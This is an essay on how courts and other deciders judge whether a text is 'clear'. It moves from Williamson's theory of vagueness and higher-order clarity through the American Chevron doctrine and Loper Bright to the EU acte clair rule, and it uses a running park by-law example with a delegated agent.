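In *Reply to Yli-Vakkuri*, Williamson restates his view that borderline cases are cases of unavoidable ignorance. He thinks that "bald" has a sharp boundary, but that nobody can know where it lies. If English speakers used the word very slightly differently, the boundary would shift a little and none of them could detect the change. He also holds that knowledge requires safety, which means that a person knows something only if she was in no danger of being wrong in a closely similar case. Someone who applies the word to a man one hair inside the boundary is therefore right only by luck. She can know that a man is bald only if he is far enough inside the boundary to leave a margin for error.

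Knowing that one knows something requires its own margin for error. A person can therefore know something without being able to know that she knows it, and a case can be clear without it being clear that it is clear.

Suppose the council lines up 100 wheeled objects, from a doll's pram to a removal lorry, each slightly bigger than the last. The by-law clearly allows the first 60. Let the margin be five places, so that an object is *clearly* clear only if the next five objects are clear as well. Objects 56 to 60 fail this test, which leaves 55. If the council also requires it to be clear that an object is clearly clear, another five drop out. After *n* such demands beyond simple clarity, the agent may decide 60 − 5*n* of the objects alone, and after 12 it may decide none. It must then refer even the doll's pram to the by-law officer, although the by-law clearly allows it.

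This result favors the critic only if the agent has to meet all 12 demands. The council told the agent to decide clear cases, and object 58 is a clear case. The instruction doesn't require it to be clear that object 58 is clear. A critic who says that the agent must establish this first is adding a condition that people could not meet either. Endicott reports that Williamson accepts that, except for logical truths, there is a limit to how many times over anyone can know that they know something.

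The critic can fairly reply that an agent who cannot tell object 58 from object 62 will sometimes decide object 62. This risk of mistakes may justify giving up five or ten objects for safety, but hardly all 60.

The wording of the council's instruction also affects which cases the agent refers. If the true boundary lies between objects 65 and 66 and the margin is five, objects 61 to 70 are borderline, but none is *clearly* borderline, because each lies within five places of a clear case. So if the council had told the agent to decide everything except clearly unclear cases, the agent would never refer anything. Endicott likewise thinks that a vague word may have no clear borderline cases.

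The count reaches zero because the margin stays at five. If each demand removed half as many places as the one before (5, then 2.5, then 1.25), the total removed would never exceed 10, and the first 50 objects would remain after any number of demands. But there would then be a sharp line between objects 50 and 51, which a vague term is supposed to lack. Endicott proves more generally that someone who keeps replacing each boundary with a new band of doubtful cases will either use up all the clear cases or arrive at a sharp boundary. He concludes that the image of boundaries is misleading, and prefers to say that a vague word applies to whatever is sufficiently similar to its standard examples. Wright (2010), in *The Illusion of Higher-Order Vagueness*, also questions the endless hierarchy. He finds it plausible that new definitions never make a vague word fully precise, but doubts that this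 is enough to generate ever more kinds of borderline case.

Some people deny that a case can be clear without being clearly clear. Bobzien, in *If it's clear, then it's clear that it's clear, or is it?*, argues that philosophers have used two notions of clarity. Clarity is "concealable", as in Williamson's theory, if a case may be clear while it is unclear whether it is clear, and "self-revealing" if any doubt about whether a case is clear makes it unclear. Many people do hear a contradiction in saying that Tallulah is clearly tall but it is unclear whether she is clearly tall.

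A council could adopt the self-revealing notion by telling its agent to refer a request whenever the agent has the slightest doubt of any kind. Any object that met the first of the 12 demands would then meet all the others, but probably fewer than 60 objects would meet the first. Bobzien also argues that self-revealing clarity is compatible with higher-order vagueness, so the council could not assume that it had drawn a sharp line.

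### Clear to whom, and by what standard

Barker (2009), in *Clarity and the Grammar of Skepticism*, argues that people who call something clear are talking about evidence. The row of objects makes clarity look instead like a property of the objects, as their weight is. Barker describes photographs of two women, Abby in a white coat with a stethoscope round her neck and Nawal in ordinary clothes. "It is clear that Abby is a doctor" means, roughly, that the evidence available to everyone concerned justifies concluding that she is. It is not clear from the photograph that Nawal is a doctor, even if the speaker knows that she is. How much evidence is needed to justify such a conclusion depends partly on the stakes.

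"Clear" need not mean clear to the speaker. A professor who whispers "Is it clear that I'm drunk?" in a faculty meeting is asking whether his colleagues can tell.

If Barker is right, the instruction "decide the clear cases" is incomplete until the council chooses a reference group and a threshold. An agent that relies on an unpublished council memo might find a request clear when an applicant who has read only the by-law could not.

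Barker also shows that "clear" is vague even when it describes something precise. The number 1,000,003 is either prime or not. A computer can test it in rounds, using a random number each time. A number that is not prime has at most an even chance of passing any one round, so each pass reduces the doubt. After the number passes two rounds, it is not clear that it is prime. After 100 it may well be clear, at least for securing a small card payment, yet no single round seems to make the difference. But Barker does not think that clarity is just high probability, because it is not clear that a given lottery ticket will lose, however many tickets have been sold. *Vagueness, uncertainty and degrees of clarity* (2010), by Égré and Bonnay, also treats clarity as a matter of degree. Its model comes from signal detection theory, which describes how observers tell a signal from noise.

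The council could complete its instruction with the survey rule the two clerks argued over, which requires 95% agreement. Counting the answers settles whether a case is clear if the rule concerns only the 100 people surveyed, but not if they represent the whole town. When 95 of them agree, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all residents who agree runs from about 89% to 98%. (Intervals calculated this way contain the true share in about 95% of samples.) The required 95% lies inside this interval, so it is uncertain whether the town meets the requirement. Even if exactly 95% of residents agree, a repeat survey would find 95 or more in agreement only about six times in ten.

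The council might respond by requiring the whole interval to lie above 95%. A sample of 100 would then have to be unanimous, since 99 in agreement puts the lower end just under 95%. If the council also required a 99% interval, even a unanimous sample of 100 would fall short. Each stricter requirement leaves fewer clear cases, as it did with the row of objects. But the council can recover some of them by asking more people, since 970 in agreement out of 1,000 would pass both tests. It could not recover clear cases of "vehicle" by measuring the cargo bike more carefully.

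### Stopping, and having a reason to stop there

A procedure can end the regress without anyone having a reason for ending it at that point. Suppose a program scores each request, compares the score with a fixed number, and then either rules on the request or refers it. It does not also check whether the score is clearly high enough, so the regress cannot keep the agent from acting. A programmer may conclude that the regress does not matter, but a program that called every request clear, or chose at random, would stop just as reliably.

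It would be unreasonable to ask for a reason that singles out one exact point. Any reason the council gives for 95% will support 94% almost as well. But 95% can still be better than 50%, and the council can still be right to settle on one figure and publish it. Endicott mentions a by-law that requires cyclists to use lights "after dark". A magistrate might rightly read it as applying at the precise times when other laws require lights on cars. The sky looks much the same a minute before that time as a minute after, but a definite time helps cyclists, and drivers already have one.

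The need for somebody to decide is a good reason for a court to rule, but it does not justify the agent in using a threshold that nobody on the council has examined. Endicott thinks that judges have a duty to resolve disputes that is separate from their duty to apply the law, so a judge may have to settle a case that the law leaves open. The agent, unlike a judge, has authority to rule only when the case is clear. If it is unsure about object 62, it cannot argue that somebody has to decide and so it must, because the by-law officer can decide instead.

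## The Chevron doctrine, under which American courts deferred only where a statute was unclear

Congress often puts a government agency in charge of a statute, and the agency has to interpret the statute in order to enforce it. From 1984 to 2024, when someone challenged an agency's interpretation, American federal courts followed the Chevron doctrine, named after the Supreme Court case that created it. At step one, the judges asked whether the statute was clear on the point. If it was, they applied it themselves, whatever the agency thought. If it was unclear, they moved to step two, where they had to accept any reasonable interpretation the agency offered, even one they would not have chosen.

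In the Chevron case, an environmental group challenged the Environmental Protection Agency's definition of a "stationary source" of air pollution. The agency treated a whole factory as one source, so a company could install a new boiler without a special permit as long as the factory's total emissions did not rise. The group wanted the permit rules to apply to each piece of equipment. The Supreme Court concluded that Congress had not settled the question and accepted the agency's definition.

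*Administrative Law's Political Dynamics* (Barnett, Boyd and Walker, 2018) traces the doctrine partly to a wish to keep judges' politics out of such cases. The Court wanted agencies to make the policy choices that a statute left open, because agencies answer to an elected president and federal judges don't answer to voters. But judges still had to decide at step one whether the statute had left a choice open, and critics came to think that judges' politics influenced that decision.

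### Judges who could not agree that a text was clear

The Communications Act of 1934 required long-distance telephone companies to file their prices with the Federal Communications Commission, but let the commission "modify any requirement" in that part of the act. The commission relied on these words to excuse every company except AT&T, which dominated the market, from filing. In *MCI v. AT&T* (1994), five justices held that "modify" clearly means to change moderately, and that the commission had gone much further. One dictionary, *Webster's Third*, also defined the word as making "a basic or important change", but Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for the majority that almost every other dictionary contradicted it. Three justices would have accepted the commission's reading because they thought the word was flexible enough to let the commission relax a rule against monopolists for companies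 that had no monopoly.

Both sides had the same dictionaries, so they disagreed partly about how much contrary evidence makes a word unclear. Scalia also thought Congress was unlikely to have given away such a large power through a modest word, so the importance of the question counted towards his finding that the text was clear.

An even narrower split decided whether President Obama's health insurance law survived in 2012, according to Kavanaugh (2018) in *The Role of the Judiciary in Maintaining the Separation of Powers*, a lecture he gave as an appeals judge shortly before he joined the Supreme Court. The law told people to buy insurance or make a payment. The case depended on a related doctrine, constitutional avoidance, which lets a court give an unclear statute a less natural reading if the natural one would make it unconstitutional. Five justices agreed that the law, on its best reading,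 imposed a command backed by a penalty, which Congress had no power to do, although it could have imposed a tax. Kavanaugh says that on this part of the case, the five disagreed only about whether the text was unclear enough to treat the payment as a tax. Four thought it was not, but Chief Justice John Roberts thought it was, and his vote saved the law.

A court can also change its mind about whether a word is clear. James Kisor, a Vietnam veteran, wanted backdated disability benefits, and his claim depended on whether some newly found service records were "relevant" under a regulation. In 2017 an appeals court found the word unclear and accepted the reading given by the Department of Veterans Affairs, under a doctrine related to Chevron that covered agencies' interpretations of their own regulations. The Supreme Court sent the case back in *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), telling judges to use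 every ordinary tool of interpretation before they call a regulation ambiguous. In 2020 the appeals court reconsidered the case and decided, over a dissent, that the same word had only one reasonable meaning, which was the department's, so Kisor lost again.

### "How clear is clear?"

In a 1989 article in the *Duke Law Journal*, Scalia asked "How clear is clear?" and predicted that judges would fight over this question when applying Chevron. He expected textualists like himself, who look for a statute's meaning in its words and their context, to find ambiguity less often than judges who also consult the record of debates in Congress. A textualist would therefore defer to agencies less often, even while supporting the doctrine. Raymond Kethledge, an appeals judge quoted by Barnett and colleagues, reported after nearly ten years on the bench that he had never found a statute ambiguous.

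Kavanaugh complained that judges have no guide to how clear a statute must be. He called a statute clear if the balance favoured one reading by about "65/35 or 60/40". He thought some of his colleagues applied something more like 90/10, at least in certain cases. He could point to no precedent that made either threshold correct. He added that even if the judges agreed on 80/20, they would have no reliable way to tell whether a given sentence met it.

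Suppose three judges each think it 70% likely that a statute forbids what an agency has done. One requires 60% confidence to call a statute clear, so she votes to strike down the agency's rule. The other two require 90%, so they call the statute unclear and vote to uphold the rule. All three hold the same view of the law, but the rule survives because the majority used a threshold that no statute or precedent supplied. Kavanaugh said he had sat on cases in which judges agreed that an agency's reading was not the best one and still split over the result in this way.

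He thought most judges applied the doctrine as faithfully as they could, but that policy preferences could affect a judge's decision about clarity without the judge noticing. The procedure made this more likely. Because the parties argued both steps at once, a judge deciding whether a statute was unclear already knew which reading the agency had chosen, and so who would win if she found it unclear. The town in the park example could avoid some of this, since its agent sorts each request before the by-law officer has ruled on it.

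### What the appeals courts did

*Chevron in the Circuit Courts* (Barnett and Walker, 2017) covers 1,558 agency readings of statutes that federal appeals courts reviewed in published decisions citing Chevron from 2003 to 2013. Where the judges applied the two steps, they found the statute clear and stopped at step one 30% of the time. The agency won 39% of those cases. In the other 70%, the judges went on to step two, where the agency won 93.8% of the time.

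An agency was very likely to win once it had persuaded the court that a statute was unclear. The causation may partly run the other way, because judges who already found an agency's reading sensible had less reason to insist that the statute ruled it out. Either way, agencies were most likely to lose at step one, where the court decided whether the statute was clear.

The two then worked with Boyd, a political scientist, to test whether judges' politics predicted whether they found a statute clear. They used a slightly larger set of 1,613 agency readings, including some from cases decided under a weaker form of deference. They scored each judge from liberal to conservative based on the politics of the appointing president and the judge's home-state senators, then averaged the scores of the judges in the majority. They classified agency readings that favoured employers or polluters as conservative,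 and those that favoured employees or immigrants as liberal.

| Agency's reading | Readings in the analysis | Most liberal panels finding the statute clear | Most conservative panels finding the statute clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | 336 | 19% | 40% |
| Conservative | 708 | 41% | 27% |

These percentages are a statistical model's predictions for panels at the two ends of the range, and most panels fell between them. Each group found the statute clear more often when the agency had gone against its politics, since a finding of clarity freed the judges to reject the agency's reading. The evidence for this is weak, because each effect is only about 1.7 standard errors from zero, which is statistically significant at the 10% level but not at the usual 5% level. The two effects are a little more convincing together because both run in the expected direction. Even the panels most opposed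 to an agency's reading found the statute unclear about 60% of the time, and so went on to the step that agencies nearly always won.

Barnett and colleagues found no support for Scalia's prediction. Across all 1,142 readings in the combined analysis, conservative panels were no more likely than liberal ones to find a statute clear. The test is indirect because it measures politics, while Scalia was talking about interpretive method. Many textualists are conservative, but many conservative judges may not read statutes as he did.

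Judges were less likely to call a statute clear when the opinion mentioned that the agency had held its view for a long time. This predicted clarity judgments more reliably than politics did, and the association was statistically significant at the 5% level in every version of the analysis. Judges may have taken an old and stable interpretation as a sign that Congress had left room for it. But a judge who has already found a statute unclear also has more reason to mention the interpretation's age, because it helps to show that the agency was reasonable.

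### The court's certainty, or an answer others could predict

Some scholars think that clarity tests are defensible once judges say what the tests are for. Richard Re, a law professor, points out that when a court calls a law clear, one party wins as a result. The court therefore needs a reason for calling it clear, and he argues that this reason should come from the purpose of the doctrine the court is applying. "Clear" could mean that the deciding court is certain of the answer, or that other interpreters would predictably have reached the same one.

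Certainty and agreement do not always occur together. A mathematician may be certain of the solution to a puzzle that most who attempt it cannot solve. People who receive a garbled message about a meeting in New York may all guess that it means the clock at Grand Central Station, though none of them is certain and all could be wrong.

Re finds both meanings of "clear" in a pair of Supreme Court cases about the warnings that police must give before they question a suspect in custody. In 2004 the Court held, five to four, that its precedents had not clearly required state judges to consider a suspect's youth when deciding whether he was in custody. In 2011 it held, again five to four, that youth is relevant to that decision. Justice Anthony Kennedy voted with the majority both times. His votes were consistent if "clear" meant that a state judge could have predicted the answer from earlier rulings,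 and the 2004 dissenters were consistent too if it meant that they themselves were sure.

According to Re, Chevron required courts to ask how certain they were of a statute's meaning, because the aim was to determine whether Congress had settled the question or left it to the agency. He thinks the Supreme Court could instead have asked what a competent agency would have expected judges to say. Disagreement among appeals courts would then have been strong evidence that a statute was unclear. Under a test of certainty, a judge who is sure of her reading can treat the judges who disagree as mistaken.

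Each meaning has a weakness. Judges tend to be overconfident, so under a test of certainty they may call a statute clear because they prefer one reading. Tests of predictability tend to grow stricter, until a case counts as clear only if an earlier one decided the same point on nearly the same facts. An agent in the park that followed such a test would refer the first pickup it encountered.

Re also doubts that percentages like Kavanaugh's mean anything definite. "80/20" might be a tally of the arguments on each side, the chance that a judge would keep her opinion if she learned everything relevant, or the share of qualified lawyers who would agree with her in a poll. These figures could differ widely for the same statute. The town's survey rule avoids this problem because it specifies a poll.

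### Being surer when more is at stake

Doerfler (2018), in *High-Stakes Interpretation*, defends judges against the usual charge that they are dishonest when they find the same kind of wording clear in a small case and unclear in a large one. He argues that to call a statute's meaning clear is in effect to claim to know what it means, and that people are right to claim knowledge less readily when a mistake would have serious consequences. If Jane is in no hurry, she can glance at the timetable and say she knows that her train comes at seven, but the same glance no longer seems enough if she must not be late. On this view, a court about to strike down an act of Congress also faces high stakes, so it should want more evidence before it calls the act's meaning clear.

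Doerfler presents this as a point about knowledge, which judges could accept whatever their politics. But a judge can't apply it without a view of which mistakes are worse, and he shows that under Chevron this view depended on what the judge feared. A judge who worried about unelected judges making environmental policy would want to be very sure that Congress had settled a question before saying so. One who worried more about agencies taking over the work of courts would see less danger in declaring a statute clear and would need only ordinary evidence. They could read the same sentence with equal care and honestly disagree about whether it was clear enough.

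Another of his examples is the rule of lenity in criminal law, under which courts are supposed to resolve unclear statutes in the defendant's favour. In *Lockhart v. United States* (2016), a man faced a longer sentence if he had an earlier conviction for "aggravated sexual abuse, sexual abuse, or abusive sexual conduct involving a minor or ward". His earlier conviction was for abusing an adult. The Supreme Court held that the last five words limited only the last item in the list, so the longer sentence applied. Justice Elena Kagan disagreed, arguing that a client who asks for "a house, condo, or apartment in New York" would be annoyed to hear about condos in Maryland. Frank Easterbrook, a prominent textualist judge, later said that he had no idea who was right, but the Court had not found the statute unclear enough for lenity.

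Doerfler concludes that in criminal cases courts call a statute clear whenever they have any opinion about its best reading, as if almost nothing were at stake. He thinks this is wrong, because a conviction brings punishment and lasting disgrace. His criticism seems fair, and it is about the judges' values, because nothing in the grammar of the sentencing law could show that they were too quick to call it clear.

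In a later article, *How Clear is “Clear”?*, Doerfler (2023) divides clarity tests into evidence rules and decision rules. An evidence rule governs which materials a court may read. For example, it may let the court consult the debates in Congress only if the text is unclear. The main test of such a rule is whether it helps the court find the right meaning. A decision rule governs what the court does if it is still unsure after reading everything. Chevron was a decision rule, and so is lenity. Judging a decision rule means asking which mistake would be safer, which Doerfler calls a practical question.

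The park agent could have a rule of each kind. "Read the council minutes if the by-law is unclear" is an evidence rule, and "refer the request if it is unclear" is a decision rule. *How Clear is “Clear”?* recommends applying any evidence rule first, so the agent should read the minutes before it decides whether to refer the request. "Unclear" also need not mean the same thing in both instructions. Reading the minutes takes the agent almost no effort, so a slight doubt is reason enough to read them, but the officer's time is scarce, so referring the request should require more doubt.

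### Whether these defences give the critic what he wants

Both scholars accept that the bar for clarity depends on values, and Re says so openly. He describes several ways of setting it, such as minimizing errors, guarding against the worst errors, or protecting vulnerable people even if that means more errors overall. He doesn't think facts or a theory of knowledge could settle which one to use. According to *How Clear is “Clear”?*, a text is clear if it is clear enough for present purposes, and judges who disagree about the bar are often disagreeing about the purpose of a legal doctrine.

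This means accepting the critic's claim that clarity judgments rest on values, at least for decision rules. But the Supreme Court could have made that value judgment once, in advance, by setting how clear a statute had to be under Chevron and explaining why, as Re suggests. In forty years it never did. Judges instead chose the threshold themselves, case by case, and many probably did not notice they were making a choice.

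A strict bar in criminal cases would be easy to defend, even though it rests on a value, because few people would deny that a wrongful conviction is a serious harm. But Americans disagree about whether they have more to fear from agencies or from judges, and that disagreement is close to the centre of their politics. Under Chevron, judges were supposed to avoid policy choices by deciding whether a statute was clear, yet that decision depended on which of the two they thought was more to be feared. The critic's objection therefore seems right about Chevron.

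### Loper Bright, and what it costs to drop the test

Kavanaugh proposed that judges stop asking whether statutes are clear. He argued that they should instead find the best reading and apply it, because they know how to do that and can usually do it impartially. He would still let an agency choose among the options allowed by an open-ended word such as "reasonable" or "feasible". He would also let judges depart from the best reading if it was absurd, which would presumably allow an ambulance into a park that bans vehicles.

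The Supreme Court adopted much of this approach in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), a dispute over whether herring fishermen had to pay for the observers that the government made them carry. Roberts, writing for the majority, relied mainly on the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which requires courts to decide questions of law. But he also attacked the clarity test. He repeated Scalia's question from 1989 and said that the Court was no closer to an answer. He thought ambiguity was a poor test for dividing authority between courts and agencies, because one judge might see it everywhere and another might never find any. In his view a statute has a "single, best meaning" however hard it is to read, and judges must find it. They may still learn from an agency's opinion but no longer have to accept it.

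The new approach ends the dispute over whether a statute counts as clear at 60/40 or only at 90/10. At least where there are only two possible readings, the bar is in effect just over half, so a judge who is 51% sure that an agency is wrong must now rule against it. This treats wrongly overruling an agency as no worse than wrongly upholding it, which is also a judgment about how bad each mistake is. Roberts could answer that Congress made that judgment in 1946. If so, at least an elected body made it in advance, though the dissenting justices read the 1946 act differently.

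It is also not obvious that the ruling leaves less room for judges' preferences. *How Clear is "Clear"?*, published the year before, argues that a judge who can exaggerate how clear a statute is can just as easily describe a slightly worse reading as the best one. On this view, the ruling only changes what a biased judge has to misrepresent.

Appeals court data suggest that abolishing Chevron could even make politics matter more, as Barnett and colleagues warned in 2018. When judges applied Chevron to a liberal agency reading, the most liberal panels were 25 percentage points more likely to accept it than the most conservative ones. Without Chevron, the gap was 63 points. For conservative readings, the gap was 23 points with Chevron and 36 without. But the judges had some say in whether Chevron applied, and liberal panels were less likely to apply it when the agency's reading was conservative.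 The cases with and without Chevron were therefore not alike to begin with, and the doctrine may account for only part of the difference.

In her *Loper Bright* dissent, Kagan gave examples of questions that judges would now have to decide, such as when a chain of amino acids counts as a "protein" under a law on the approval of medicines. Someone has to choose, even though the statute may give little guidance, and a judge knows less about the question than the agency's scientists. She also pointed out that many other legal doctrines depend on ambiguity and that courts manage to apply them. The ruling left those doctrines in place, so judges must still decide whether a statute is clear enough to imprison someone, even though they no longer ask whether it is clear enough to overrule an agency.

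Under the majority's ruling, a statute may still give an agency discretion, and the judge then checks only that the agency stayed within its limits and acted reasonably. But judges must first decide whether the statute gives such discretion. This is easy when the statute expressly tells an agency to define a term, but harder when it uses a word like "appropriate", which might give the agency a choice or might merely be vague. Judges now answer this question too by looking for the best reading of the statute, so they do not need a separate test of clarity, which would restart the regress.

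A court could give up its clarity test because it already had the authority to decide every case before it. If the town council dropped its own test, it would have to either let the agent rule on the cargo bike as well as the pickup or send the officer every letter, including the one about the toy car.

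## Acte clair, under which European courts must refer a question unless its answer is obvious

Much like the park's agent, a national court in the European Union can refer what it finds unclear. Article 267 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets any national court put a question about EU law to the Court of Justice in Luxembourg, which has the final say on what that law means. The national court suspends the case, waits for the answer and then gives judgment itself. Courts of last instance, whose decisions nobody can appeal, must refer such questions. If Portugal's highest court misreads a directive, lower Portuguese courts are likely to follow that reading, and the directive will then mean something different in Portugal than in Finland.

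The treaty makes no exception for easy questions, but the Court of Justice created one in 1982. Lawyers call it *acte clair*, after a French doctrine about texts too clear to need interpreting. As under Chevron, judges may decide for themselves if they find the text clear but must otherwise defer to another institution.

### The wool importers

The exception comes from the Court of Justice's *C.I.L.F.I.T. v Ministry of Health* (1982), usually called CILFIT. Italian textile firms disputed a health inspection charge on imported wool, arguing among other things that a European regulation banned such charges on animal products. The health ministry replied that the regulation obviously did not cover wool, so Italy's highest court did not need to refer the point to the Court of Justice. The Italian court was unsure whether an obvious answer excused it from the duty to refer, so it referred that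 question.

Those who advised the Court of Justice disagreed about when a national court should have to refer a question. The importers wanted a reference whenever a court of last instance had to interpret European law, however clear the text looked. The Italian government wanted to exempt questions that were manifestly unfounded. The European Commission, which enforces EU law, thought a court could decide alone if the answer was "obvious to any lawyer with a modicum of experience", but it also wanted a reference if there was the slightest doubt.

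The Court of Justice held that a court of last instance need not refer a question if it cannot affect the outcome, if the Court has already answered it, or if the correct answer is "so obvious as to leave no scope for any reasonable doubt". Before concluding that the answer is obvious, the national court must be convinced that it would be equally obvious to the Court of Justice and the courts of the other member states.

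The judgment also lists what makes European law hard to interpret. Every language version is equally authentic, so interpreting a provision involves comparing them. A term may mean something different in European law than in national law, even where all the versions agree. A judge also has to read each provision in the light of European law as a whole and its objectives. Fuller would have approved of this last requirement, because it makes a judge consider purpose before calling a text clear.

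### Clear to the other courts

Under the Commission's formula, an answer was obvious if lawyers with some experience would find it so, and a judge in Rome could have pictured lawyers she knew. The Court of Justice instead required her to consider whether judges in other member states would find it obvious. Even if she is certain of her own reading, she must refer the question if she expects the Danish courts to read the provision differently. This test resembles Re's idea that "clear" can mean predictable agreement.

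The Court justified its choice of reference group by saying that the duty to refer exists to stop national courts from interpreting the law differently. That reason rests on a value, since someone could prefer quick local justice to uniform law. But the member states had already accepted that value when they signed a treaty with a duty to refer, and the Court announced the test in advance for everyone. The choice was therefore a judgment made when the test was designed. The American Supreme Court never made such a judgment about how clear a statute had to be.

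The Court of Justice did not say how convinced a judge must be. Suppose that the Court and one court from each of the other member states each have a 99% chance of agreeing with her, independently. In 1982 there were nine other member states, so the chance that all these courts agreed was about 90%. With 26 others, it is about 76%. Real courts read the same precedents, so their opinions are not independent and the true fall is probably smaller. Still, if judges took the test literally, each enlargement of the union made it stricter without anyone having decided that it should be.

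The number of languages has also grown, from the seven the Commission mentioned in CILFIT to the 24 the Court of Justice now works with. Few judges could compare them all. People who have to obey EU law face the same problem, because they cannot rely on their own language version alone, as Van der Jeught (2025) points out in *The Multilingualism Paradox*. A provision that looks clear to a Finnish company reading it in Finnish may be doubtful when compared with the Spanish text.

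A judge also cannot poll her colleagues abroad. She has to predict their answer, and her best evidence is often how the text strikes her. If she finds it obvious, she will tend to assume that they would too. Whether they would is a factual question, but when she answers it, she may feel much as if she were testing her own certainty.

### When other courts disagree

On the same day in 2015, the Court of Justice ruled on two cases where judges had evidence that others disagreed. *Ferreira da Silva e Brito* concerned the staff of a Portuguese charter airline that had closed. TAP, the national airline, had taken over some of its planes and flights, and the staff argued that this was a "transfer of a business", which would have protected their jobs under a European directive. Portuguese courts had given conflicting decisions on the concept, but Portugal's Supreme Court found the directive clear,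 rejected the claim and refused to refer the question. The Court of Justice held that it should have referred it. Conflicting decisions alone would not have been conclusive, but the concept had also repeatedly caused difficulty in other member states.

In *X and van Dijk*, the Dutch Supreme Court thought it knew the answer to a question about the social insurance of boatmen on the Rhine, but then learned that a Dutch appeal court had referred a question on the same issue. The Supreme Court asked whether the lower court's doubt meant the answer could not be obvious. The Court of Justice said it did not, and that the Supreme Court need not wait for the reply to the lower court's question.

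Michal Bobek, then one of the advocates general who advise the Court of Justice before it rules, concluded from the two cases that the Court worried more about disagreement between member states than within one. Millet (2022), who discloses having worked on the draft, summarises his argument in *Cilfit Still Fits*. Bobek's reading fits the wording of CILFIT, where the comparison is with the courts of *other* member states. But a doubt in a Dutch appeal court is at least some evidence about what a Danish judge might think.

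Bobek wanted a more objective test. Under his proposal, a court of last instance would have to refer any general question of interpretation that had more than one reasonably possible answer and that existing case law did not settle. If the parties put forward two possible readings, the judge could not ignore the difference between them just because she preferred one.

Millet was writing about *Consorzio Italian Management* (2021), in which companies that cleaned Italian railway stations wanted a higher price under their contract. The Court of Justice kept the CILFIT test but adjusted it. According to Millet, judges no longer have to examine every language version, but they must bear in mind the differences they know about, especially those that the parties point out. The judge must now be convinced that the answer would be equally obvious to other courts *of last instance*, but not that it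 would be obvious to lower courts. If she learns that courts in her own country or abroad have interpreted the provision in different ways, the Court of Justice expects her to be "particularly vigilant".

The Court held that another possible reading does not create a reasonable doubt unless the national court finds it "sufficiently plausible". It did not adopt Bobek's proposal about competing readings. The Court's test leaves much of the decision to the national judge, who decides how plausible a reading has to be before it counts.

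Under Bobek's version, the judge would still have had to decide whether a second reading of the law was reasonable, because a losing lawyer will always produce one. But the likely mistakes would have been different. Courts would have referred more questions that turned out to be easy, and would have had less room to dismiss a reading that a foreign court might have accepted.

### How often courts decide alone

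According to Bobek, courts of last instance do not really apply the CILFIT conditions, and he gave examples of courts that substituted their own. If he is right, we may learn little from the published test about how these judges decide whether a question is clear.

From 2020 to 2023, the immigration chamber of the Council of State, the highest Dutch administrative court, gave 11,047 judgments on the merits. In 85% of them, or roughly 9,400, it gave only summary reasons, consisting of a few standard sentences. The Court of Justice's annual statistics for those years show between 500 and 600 references a year from all the courts of the European Union together. The chamber therefore decided about four times as many cases with summary reasons as all those courts referred.

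That comparison shows how many cases such courts have to sort, but not how often they wrongly refuse to refer. Many of the 9,400 appeals may have raised no question of EU law, or one that the Court of Justice had already answered. Even a full count of references would not show how many refusals were wrong, because a country whose courts refer little may have judges who are reluctant to refer or just easy cases. To find the wrong refusals, someone would have to reread the cases that the courts did not refer.

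Bobic (2025) notes that the highest courts refer more questions per court than lower courts do, but not more in total. This may be partly because they have a duty to refer, and probably also because hard questions are more likely to reach them.

### Having to say why it is obvious

*Consorzio* also introduced a duty to give reasons. A court of last instance that decides not to refer must show which of the three exceptions applies.

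Two later rulings closed gaps in this duty. In the Court of Justice's *KUBERA, trgovanje s hrano in pijačo, d.o.o. v Republika Slovenija* (2024), Slovenian customs had detained 87,600 cans of Red Bull that a trader bought in Türkiye. The trader asked Slovenia's Supreme Court for leave to appeal. It also asked the court to refer the case to the Court of Justice if it disagreed with the trader's reading of a customs regulation. The Supreme Court could refuse leave without considering whether it had to refer, and it gave no reasons beyond a statement that the case did not meet the conditions. The Court of Justice ruled that a supreme court may filter its cases, but must first check whether it has to refer the European question, and must give reasons if it decides that it does not.

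The Court of Justice's *Remling* (2026) dealt with the Dutch summary judgments. A Moroccan man whose wife and children are Dutch had applied for a residence permit. The Council of State thought existing case law clearly answered his question, and Dutch law allowed it to reject his appeal with a standard statement that no further reasons were necessary. The Council said that it always examined an appeal in full, even when the judgment did not show it, and that explaining every refusal to refer would take a lot of time. The Court of Justice held that the standard statement was not enough. A court of last instance must give "specific and concrete" reasons whenever it decides not to refer a question, even if neither party has asked for a reference. It may adopt the lower court's reasons if that court explained why an exception to the duty to refer applied.

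Tamara Ćapeta, the advocate general in the case, had suggested a more lenient rule. According to *CJEU Case C-767/23 / Opinion*, an entry in the EU Fundamental Rights Agency's database, she would have accepted summary reasons as long as they let the parties understand why the court had not referred the question. The man's lawyer told Courthouse News that the ruling effectively ends standardised reasoning.

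How much a court has to write depends on the exception it uses. A few words are usually enough if the question is irrelevant, and a citation may be enough if the Court of Justice has already answered an identical one. A court that relies on obviousness generally has to write more, because it must say why it is convinced that the other courts of last instance and the Court of Justice would find the answer equally obvious, though it does not have to establish in detail that they would agree.

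Giving reasons makes the judge write down her prediction about other courts, so a reader can check it. If she writes that no court has ever read the provision differently, a lawyer can prove her wrong by producing, say, a Belgian judgment that did. If she writes that the other reading is implausible, a reader has less to check, because the disagreement is then about how plausible that reading must be before the answer stops being obvious. Readers can therefore spot a mistake about what other courts think more easily than an unusual threshold for what counts as obvious.

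Writing reasons may also change the decision, since a judge who cannot explain why the answer is obvious may start to doubt that it is. It is less certain that this would work on the park's agent, because a language model can easily write a fluent paragraph defending almost any refusal. The council would therefore learn more from reasons that name something it can look up, such as an earlier ruling by the officer on the same kind of bike.

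### Referring the question of when to refer

The meaning of Article 267 is a question of EU law, so a court of last instance that is unsure whether it must refer a question may have to refer that uncertainty too. This is the regress argument in practice, and it happened in *CILFIT*, *X and van Dijk*, *Consorzio*, *Kubera* and *Remling*. In *X and van Dijk* and *Remling*, the national judges thought they knew the answer to the underlying question and referred only because they were unsure what that allowed them to do.

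The regress has not stopped courts from deciding cases, because the Court of Justice answers each of these questions with a general rule that later courts can apply without asking again. The Court's authority to answer was enough, even without a precise boundary for what counts as "obvious".

The delay was a real drawback, however. The Council of State made its reference in *Remling* in December 2023 and received the answer in March 2026. The applicant waited more than two years for a ruling on what reasons his judges had to give, and his case then went back to them.

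### Who can complain

CILFIT describes the reference procedure as cooperation between courts, not as a remedy for the parties. A party can ask for a reference but has no right to one, and if a court of last instance refuses, the party has no ordinary appeal.

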